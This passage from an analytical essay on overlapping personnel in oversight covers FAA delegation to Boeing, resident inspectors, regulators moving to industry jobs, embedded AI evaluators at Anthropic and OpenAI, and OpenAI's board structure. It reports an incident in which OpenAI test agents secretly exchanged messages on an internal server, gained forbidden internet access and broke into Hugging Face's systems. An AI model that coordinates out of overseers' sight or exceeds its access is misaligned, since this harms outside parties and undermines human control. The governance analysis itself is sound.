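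For each part of a design, Boeing submits a certification plan listing the rules that apply and the tests or analyses that will show compliance. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate. When it delegates one, Boeing engineers do the analysis, and another Boeing engineer, acting for the FAA, decides whether it shows compliance and signs the finding. The FAA spot-checks this work and issues the certificate for the whole aircraft.

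The FAA used to appoint these signatories individually, and they dealt directly with FAA staff. In 2009 Boeing moved to a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, in which the FAA authorises the company and the company picks and manages the signatories. Boeing's unit grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had just over 40.

This system certified the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, one faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

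The final report of the House transportation committee (2020) describes a 2016 Boeing survey of its signatories, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. At least four signatories knew about this result. The overlap was supposed to bring such information to the regulator, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

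However, the FAA might have missed the danger even if it had delegated none of the work. During flight testing, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, raising the limit on each movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change but that key FAA certification engineers did not. In January 2020, a committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the delegation system was sound and should continue.

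In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each signatory individually and give each an FAA adviser, which partly restored the older arrangement. A company supervisor who interferes with a signatory's work can face a civil penalty. The FAA also may not delegate findings on new safety-critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

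These rules reduced the pressure but did not remove it. In 2021 the FAA interviewed a small sample of Boeing's signatories, and about a third described obstacles to being open with the regulator. An expert panel that Congress had required reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that left fewer opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide whom to lay off first. As long as Boeing pays the signatories, it's hard to see how any rule could completely prevent retaliation.

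The FAA has also used a simpler method, taking delegated work back. Each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned some of this work, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. That schedule lets the FAA compare Boeing's inspections with its own, which it couldn't do before. If inspectors consistently found fewer defects in Boeing's weeks, that would be a warning. The FAA renewed Boeing's wider authorisation in mid-2025 for three years instead of the usual five.

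### Inspectors with a desk inside

Resident inspectors work under the reverse arrangement, in which the regulator employs them and the company provides their office. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and now normally has at least two at each operating site. They live nearby, walk through the control room and read the plant's internal problem reports. Federal rules require the operator to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and forbid it to warn staff that an inspector is coming. Plants fund most of the NRC's budget through fees, but a plant cannot choose its inspectors or cut their pay.

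Inspectors with this much access can still miss a serious problem. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the high-pressure coolant. GAO (2004) found that the NRC should have noticed the corrosion. The commission had looked less closely because it considered Davis-Besse a good performer, and the operator had supplied incomplete and inaccurate information. It is hard to say how much resident inspectors improve safety in general, because every American plant has had them for decades, leaving no comparison group.

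Large banks have even more inspectors in residence. In early 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase. A team of the bank's London traders was then building a position in credit derivatives that eventually lost $6.2 billion. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had left the portfolio out of reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had failed to follow up on warning signs in the reports it did receive. The examiners learned the size of the position from the press.

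People who have worked as examiners describe a social kind of capture that involves no bribe or promise of a job. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had not acted before the financial crisis. One interviewee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim found that examiners sought consensus and deferred to the banks, partly because they needed the banks' cooperation to get information. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed stationed at Goldman Sachs in 2011, secretly recorded 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. She had concluded that Goldman had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors pressed her to soften the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months and denied that her findings were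 the reason. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right.

These accounts come from a few people, and successful supervision rarely makes the news. Larger studies suggest that close supervision works on average. Each regional Federal Reserve Bank pays the most attention to the largest banks in its own district, so *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares banks in the top five of their district with similar banks that rank lower in theirs. The top-ranked banks received more hours of supervision, held less risky loans and had steadier earnings, yet they grew as fast and were as profitable as the others. Because the comparison measures only attention, it cannot show whether examiners do better based in the bank or in their own office. A group of foreign supervisors who reviewed the OCC in 2013 questioned whether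 its examiners should be based in the banks at all.

### Leaving for the industry

An official who expects to work in the industry she oversees could be lenient, to please a future employer. But she could also be strict, because firms want to hire people who know the rules thoroughly and have shown they can win cases. Economists have found evidence of both effects.

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office, whose examiners often leave to join law firms that file patent applications. Examiners have little say over which applications they receive, so differences in their approval rates are unlikely to come from differences in the applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted about 13% to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. For an examiner who would normally approve 65 applications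 out of 100, that means approving roughly 73 to 77. The patents granted to these firms were also of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. Examiners showed much of the same leniency to other firms that might have hired them but didn't.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend such cases had generally been tougher, as measured by the damages collected, whether criminal charges followed and whether the SEC sued the chief executive personally, though in some subsets of the cases the pattern was reversed. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied the careers of more than 35,000 bank regulators and found that more of them moved to the private sector when enforcement was intense. This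 result is only suggestive, because banks might hire regulators for their knowledge of complicated rules, or banks in trouble might want well-connected people.

Two studies of credit rating agencies reached different conclusions. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those that other agencies gave the same companies. It found that shortly before changing jobs, analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of other companies. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire analysts whose ratings had been more accurate. Both can be true, because the prospect of a job may make someone careful in most of her work and biased about the one firm that is about to hire her.

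The effect of a possible future job on an official's work probably depends on whether the employer can observe her skill, and whether it gains more from that skill or from her leniency. A defence firm sees an SEC lawyer's skill when it faces her in court, and wants her to win cases for its clients later. A patent law firm gains directly from every application an examiner approves.

Contacts are valuable in themselves, too. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24%. Their knowledge of the Senate had not changed, so the lost revenue must have come from their connection to the senator.

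### Cooling-off periods and rotation

A *cooling-off period* is a required gap between leaving one post and taking another that could create a conflict. Under US law, a senior examiner who was responsible for a bank for at least two of her last 12 months in the job cannot accept pay from that bank for a year after she leaves, though she may join a different bank immediately.

The patent results suggest that such a narrow ban misses much of the problem, because examiners were also lenient toward firms that never hired them. A ban on working anywhere in the industry would cover this but would cost departing employees far more. Suppose an engineer earns $150,000 at a regulator and could earn $400,000 in the industry. If a one-year ban keeps her in a job at her old salary, it costs her $250,000. That is $25,000 for each year of a ten-year career at the regulator, but $125,000 for each year of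 a two-year stay. Long bans therefore most discourage short stays by specialists with recent experience, whom a regulator of a fast-changing industry badly needs.

Officials respond to restrictions on their later employment. Some US restrictions apply only above a certain salary, and in *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found an unusual number of federal salaries just below that level. In the agencies with the most regulatory power, they estimated that 32% of regulators kept their pay below the threshold, giving up about 5% of what they could have earned. These regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules. So they were still thinking about their next job, and the ban gave some of them a reason to avoid promotion.

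Rotation moves people before they grow too close to those they oversee. The NRC normally limits a resident inspector to seven years at one plant, and the OCC changes the lead examiner at a large bank about every five. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that in Florida, an inspector new to a restaurant reported around 15% more violations than one who had visited it before. Some of the extra violations may have been trivial, or things the previous inspector had reasonably decided to ignore.

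Rotation also loses experience. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, but they also reported fewer when the team had less experience or training. An extreme loss of expertise occurred in 1983, when the office supervising savings banks in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas and most of its staff did not follow. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that the savings banks then grew faster and took more risks than similar ones elsewhere.

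Overseeing organisations can rotate, as individual overseers can. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare their ratings of the same bank. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The state examiners seemed softer mainly because they gave more weight to the local economy, and the researchers found no evidence that they were softer because they hoped for jobs in banking. Alternation made these differences visible and allowed the next examiner to correct them.

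### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies are now trying the same arrangement without a regulator. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

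This would be a large change from the first outside tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI models, examined early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes that work as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty for METR to report its findings outside the companies.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require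 narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, so these terms seem to have improved during the negotiations. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

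The evaluator METR took no money from Anthropic for an assessment it finished in October, though it accepted free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm that is also to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment supports that view, since auditors became much more truthful when plants stopped choosing and paying them. Pooled payment without independent selection would solve only half the problem, because the AI companies would still decide whom to let in.

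That October assessment, which Anthropic calls separate from the embedded programme, is so far the best evidence of how METR handles close access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how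 to speed up.

METR did use its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot see much of the evidence behind METR's judgment, so they have to decide how much to trust it. Letting a government office read the unredacted version would help, without giving the details to competitors.

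OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. On 16 November it announced agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study bad behaviour in one large training run. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests.

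Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms on publication. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

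Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a first step but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main job Amodei had described. Employees may also hesitate to talk, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders. A fixed scope helps a small team finish its work, but it is a poor way to find a problem nobody has thought to ask about.

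The table compares these arrangements with the older ones.

| Overseer's people | Who employs them | What they can see | Who learns what they find | Who can halt the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's signatories | Boeing | Boeing's certification data | The FAA | The signatory can refuse to sign, and the FAA can refuse the certificate |
| Resident nuclear inspectors | The NRC | What plant employees can see | The NRC, and the public through inspection reports | The NRC |
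| Bank examiners | The bank regulator | Internal records and meetings | Mostly the regulator alone | The regulator |
| METR's team at Anthropic | METR | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can see | The public, after redactions | Anthropic |
| Apollo's team at OpenAI | Apollo | Selected models, data and staff | The public, after redactions | OpenAI |

Bank examiners must keep what they learn confidential, but their agency can give orders, whereas METR can publish but cannot order anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the power to stop something is what's missing, and note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the supervised banks before a statute made it binding. Publicity can still be a strong check if customers, investors or lawmakers react to it. It is weakest against a danger that develops within days, because a report takes weeks to write and clear.

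In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the material, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. JPMorgan's 65 examiners show that a large team is not enough by itself, but he is right about the volume of material. Evaluators are already using AI to cope with it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers later said that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. If evaluators analyse a company's models with tools built on those same models, one flaw could affect both the models' behaviour and the check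 on it, a common-cause failure that is easy to overlook. Using another developer's models for part of the analysis would reduce that risk, if the company's security rules allow it.

People can also move between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate them. Few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and AI companies pay far more than nonprofits do. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Banning evaluators from joining a company for a year after evaluating it would be a reasonable start, although the patent study suggests this would not prevent favours to other possible employers. An AI company could also buy an overseer. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though, so it resembles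 a contractor more than an overseer.

Apollo's and Transluce's engagements will end within months, and any further access will need OpenAI's agreement. An evaluator that hopes to return has a reason to avoid offending its host, as the Gujarat auditors did. A resident nuclear inspector doesn't have this worry, because the law guarantees the inspector's place at the plant. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators one of five elements of a federal law on advanced AI. Such a law's protection would depend largely on whether someone other than the developer chooses the evaluators and decides how long they stay.

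## Questions to ask about overlapping personnel, applied to OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's outside evaluators can stay only as long as the company agrees. The company also has a permanent overseer, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls it and has a committee that can stop it from releasing a model. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Earlier cases of shared people, from Boeing's signatories to Chinese state firms, suggest nine questions for deciding whether an overlap between any two bodies helps or undermines oversight. OpenAI is a useful example because two attorneys general put in writing how its arrangement is supposed to work.

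### The Foundation, the company and the safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed that a new company run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. A revised plan took effect on 28 October 2025.

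The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation. The business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation: a for-profit company that must also pursue a public purpose written into its charter. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation started with 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, against roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees, former employees and other investors. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors.

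The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the conditions OpenAI accepted. Those in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) are very similar. Six of them bear on oversight:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
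- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board and committee meetings.
- Within a year, a second director must also sit only on the Foundation's board.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

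The OpenAI Foundation's board had eight members until July 2026, when the Foundation announced that two bank chiefs, David Vélez and Robin Vince, were joining both boards. On 9 September Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), joined the Foundation's board only. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, still counted 11 members in late October.

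| Foundation director | Company board | Safety committee | Current or former post elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Member | No | Chief executive of Sierra |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Member | No | |
| Adam D'Angelo | Member | Yes | Chief executive of Quora |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Member | No | Former head of the Gates Foundation |
| Paul Nakasone | Member | Yes | Former head of the NSA and Cyber Command |
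| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Member | No | Infrastructure investor |
| Nicole Seligman | Member | Yes | Former general counsel of Sony |
| David Vélez | Member | No | Chief executive of Nubank |
| Robin Vince | Member | No | Chief executive of BNY |
| Zico Kolter | Non-voting observer | Chair | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Paul Christiano | Non-voting observer | Yes | Adviser at a US government AI centre |

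The committee column lists Christiano and the four members named in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, an interview about the restructuring, on the assumption that nobody else has joined or left.

### How many people overlap, and do they hold the deciding votes?

A single shared member on a large board mostly carries information between the two boards. Once shared members are a majority, the boards can hardly disagree, because the same people would have to vote differently on each. So the number to look for is how many shared members' votes the other members need to win. Ideally they need none. If they can never win without the people they are supposed to check, they can raise objections but cannot decide anything on their own.

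A majority of the Foundation's 11 directors is six, so if everyone votes, Kolter and Christiano need at least four of the nine directors who also sit on the company's board. The nine can pass anything without them. Kolter also needed four shared directors' votes when the restructuring took effect, because the board then had eight members and he was the only one who wasn't on both boards. Christiano's arrival alone would have cut the number to three, but Vélez and Vince had joined both boards two months earlier, which kept it at four. Four of the nine would have to leave the company's board before the Foundation-only directors had a majority. The British cap of one third for ring-fenced banks would allow only three shared directors on a board of this size.

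OpenAI appointed a second Foundation-only director seven weeks before the deadline, though it's debatable whether the appointment fit the wording of California's condition. The memorandum says that "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair will serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI's own page said a second director would "transition" to that role. Read literally, this required an existing director to leave the company's board, but OpenAI appointed a new director instead. However, "current" could also mean anyone who is a director when the year ends, and Delaware asked only for two directors who don't serve on the company's board. Even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement, while calling it the bare minimum.

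Christiano's arrival made more difference on the safety committee, which can halt a release. If the committee decides by simple majority, Kolter used to need the votes of two of its three shared members to win, and he and Christiano now need only one.

The wording of the committee's power also matters when a member is absent and the other four split evenly. A tie blocks a release that needs the committee's approval but allows one that goes ahead unless the committee objects. The California memorandum mentions both an "effective approval right" and an authority to require changes, and the contract that would settle which rule applies is not public.

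### Who can appoint, pay and remove them in each role?

The Gujarat auditors became more truthful once the plants stopped choosing and paying them. The same reasoning applies to someone who holds a post on each side. It is reassuring if different people control the two posts, so that she can offend one side without losing both, but worrying if one group can remove her from both or if one post is worth far more to her than the other.

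The Foundation's board fills its own vacancies and the company's board seats, so the nine shared directors are a majority of the group that chooses both boards, including themselves. A shared director who wanted to stop a launch would annoy colleagues who could remove her from both. Kolter and Christiano have no company seat to lose, but the same majority could take them off the committee. California requires advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but not of a change in its members. The conditions guarantee that the chair will be someone who isn't on the company's board, but Kolter could still lose the job after an unpopular decision.

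Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the directors in any 12 months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics that includes former OpenAI staff. With the stakes at the time of the restructuring, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 90% of all the other shares, so it could not happen without Microsoft. The Foundation's ability to block a removal will weaken if its stake shrinks as the company issues new stock.

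Directors' ordinary pay is probably a minor issue, because several of them have much larger financial interests elsewhere. *OpenAI Report Card* lists these interests, using evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. About two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo both held shares. Taylor's company, Sierra, is one of OpenAI's partners. Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. D'Angelo's interest is the most relevant because he sits on the safety committee. A shareholder in a supplier has some reason to want OpenAI to keep growing, although delaying one model would hardly change the value of his shares.

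The California conditions require most of the company's directors to be independent, with no relationship "that could compromise their judgment". But the company's board decides who meets that test, so the directors judge one another's independence and, in effect, their own. Under a narrow reading of the test, only Altman fails, because he is an employee.

### Do they review their own decisions?

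When the board created the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its four leaders, according to OpenAI (2024), so he would have helped make safety recommendations about projects he ran. He left that September and Kolter took over as chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee also went from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations, and gained the power to delay a launch. So OpenAI had fixed the worst of the self-review problem a year before the attorneys general made the arrangement a condition.

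A less obvious overlap is that three of the five committee members also sit on the board that oversees the company's strategy and finances. Suppose that board approves a budget that depends on launching a model in October, and in September the committee hears that safety testing will take until December. Those three members would then be deciding whether to disrupt a plan they had approved. This is a weaker form of self-review than Altman's, because the directors would be checking a technical assessment done by company staff. But their commitment to the plan could still affect how they read the assessment.

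The overlap matters more when the Foundation has to approve a company decision. The Foundation must consent in writing before the company changes its stated mission, sells major assets, or creates new shares that can vote for directors. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If the sale requires any of these approvals, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors will be voting on a plan proposed by the company board, where they also sit.

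A simple remedy that changes neither board is for people who have already voted on a matter to leave any second vote on it to the others. That works as long as enough others remain, and on the Foundation's board only two do.

### Which duty wins in a conflict, and who decides on recusal?

Someone who holds two posts will eventually find that they call for different decisions, so there should be a rule, written in advance, about which comes first. Someone else should decide whether that person must step aside. If the rule is still being negotiated after the conflict has begun, the person may act before it is settled, as Stephen Friedman did when he bought Goldman Sachs shares while the New York Fed's request for a waiver was pending.

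OpenAI's rule on which duty comes first is unusually strong. Company directors normally have to consider shareholders, but OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. On paper, then, a director who sits on both boards has the same duty on each when dealing with these issues, which removes the main objection to the overlap.

In practice a lot depends on what counts as a safety issue, and OpenAI has not published a definition. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI had not run its monitors of the models' reasoning on those tests. Running them takes computing power that could go to research or paying customers. Shareholders' interests count if the board treats this as a budget question, but not if it treats it as a safety question. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement also expressed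 regret that the rule does not clearly cover lobbying, where the company's profits and the public's interest can also diverge.

The mission is also open to interpretation. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company dropped the word "safely" from the statement when it restructured, but Delaware's announcement describes the nonprofit's mission as including the safe development of AGI. Even a director who thinks only of the mission could prefer a quick launch, since OpenAI has long argued that releasing AI widely is one of the better ways to make it safe. The rule removes one improper reason for taking risks, but directors can have other reasons for taking them.

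OpenAI promised conflict-of-interest policies but has not published the details. Recusal should be enough for D'Angelo's shares in a chip supplier, because the other directors can decide without him. But it cannot handle a conflict that nine directors share. If all nine stepped aside from a dispute between the Foundation and the company, only two people would be left to run the Foundation, far short of a normal quorum.

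Shared directors must take yearly training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on the duties that go with each post. The training may be good, but it means that a company employee teaches the company's overseers how to be independent of it. If the directors balance these duties badly, the attorneys general can go to court. In May 2026 a coalition of campaign groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to evaluate whether the Foundation's structure protects well enough against conflicts, according to the Economic Security Project.

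### Does the checking body have staff and information that do not pass through them?

Wirecard's supervisors got much of their information from managers who were hiding a fraud. A checking body is much safer if it has a few staff of its own who can read the records and talk to engineers. Part-time directors who see only papers that executives prepare will probably miss whatever the executives have missed, even if everyone is honest.

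Under OpenAI's conditions, the Foundation can ask for the company's employees, research and models, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it reasonably needs. But it isn't clear that the Foundation has used this right. In a second report, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence in September that the Foundation had any staff for overseeing the company, although it had hired people to run its grants. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring, and had no chief executive. Company employees may be helping the committee without publicity. If so, they are in much the same position as Boeing's signatories, who worked for the regulator while Boeing set their pay.

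Kolter has the right to all the information that regularly goes to the company's board, and to anything else the board receives about safety. That right is of limited use when the company's leaders are themselves missing information, as the Hugging Face incident shows. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents meant to work separately began leaving each other messages on an internal server on 12 May. In late May one of the company's teams noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, so they repaired the server and restarted the tests. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems within days.

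If the warning never reached the people handling the incident, it's unlikely to have reached the company's board, so an observer at board meetings would probably not have heard it. Two or three engineers working for the committee might have picked it up by reading incident reports or asking research teams what had surprised them lately. They might also have missed it, as OpenAI's own security staff did, but the news would have had a second way to reach the committee.

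### What does the overlap achieve, and would an observer seat or a report achieve it?

People who defend an overlap should be able to name a specific benefit that shared people provide and a looser link between the two bodies would not. For the NSA and Cyber Command, that benefit was a quick decision about whether to keep listening to a network or attack it. "Alignment" or "coordination" is too general an answer, because having no check at all would bring the same advantages.

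OpenAI says in *Our structure* that it shares directors so that the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success "advance together", and to avoid "fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit. Two separate boards could give staff contradictory instructions, and a Foundation whose directors knew little about the business could make a bad decision about it. When an earlier board dismissed Altman in 2023, it had to take him back within days, partly because staff and investors did not accept its judgment. They might be more willing to accept the judgment of directors who know the company well.

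But OpenAI's structure shows that an observer seat can do much of this. Kolter chairs the committee with the greatest power over the company but has no vote on the company's board. He attends its meetings, where he can hear the arguments and ask questions, which he couldn't do with a written report. If this gives the most important overseer what he needs, it's hard to see why most of the others need a vote. The Foundation also doesn't need its own members on the company's board to control it, since it can appoint other people it trusts and replace them if they disappoint it. That power would also settle any lasting dispute between the boards.

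An observer cannot change the company's decision as it is being made. That is a reason to have perhaps two or three shared directors, who could explain the Foundation's concerns before a vote and report back afterwards, but it is a weak reason to have nine.

### Which side influences the other?

People who serve on two bodies can carry influence in either direction. In a Chinese state firm, the Party committee is supposed to direct the board, and shared members help it do so. The Foundation is supposed to direct the company on safety, but shared directors could instead lead it to adopt the company's outlook. To tell which is happening, it helps to look beyond formal powers to where the Foundation's money, staff and habits of thought come from.

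Most of the OpenAI Foundation's resources come from the company. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion. A 5% rise in the company's value would add about $10 billion, ten times the minimum the Foundation said in March it would spend over the following year. The Foundation will also get more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could lead the safety committee to favor speed. The incentive affects Kolter and Christiano even though neither gains personally, because a director who cares only about the mission may still think of what the money could do for medical research.

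Taylor chairs both boards. At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. Taylor answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". His answer was accurate about research, but it is an odd way for the Foundation's chair to describe a body that can halt the company's releases. Not For Private Gain takes it as a sign of how OpenAI's leaders think of the Foundation.

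The overlap may also protect the company's leaders from its investors. Only the Foundation can appoint company directors, so Microsoft and the other shareholders cannot replace the board with their own candidates. Not For Private Gain argues that if most Foundation directors were loyal primarily to the company, this power would mainly strengthen the sitting directors against large shareholders.

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three favour money when it conflicts with their mission, largely because AI costs so much to develop. If so, replacing a few directors would not change much. The conclusion is probably too sweeping, since companies do sometimes give up revenue for safety, as OpenAI did when it delayed models because of the committee. But the argument is a good reason to judge the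 Foundation by the decisions it has changed.

### What posts came before, and what may come after?

Overseers learn about an industry by working in it, but the prospect of a future job there can lead them to do favours for employers, as it did among US patent examiners. The ideal overseer has worked in the industry, left it some time ago and does not expect to go back. Someone whose last or next employer is the body she oversees deserves more suspicion.

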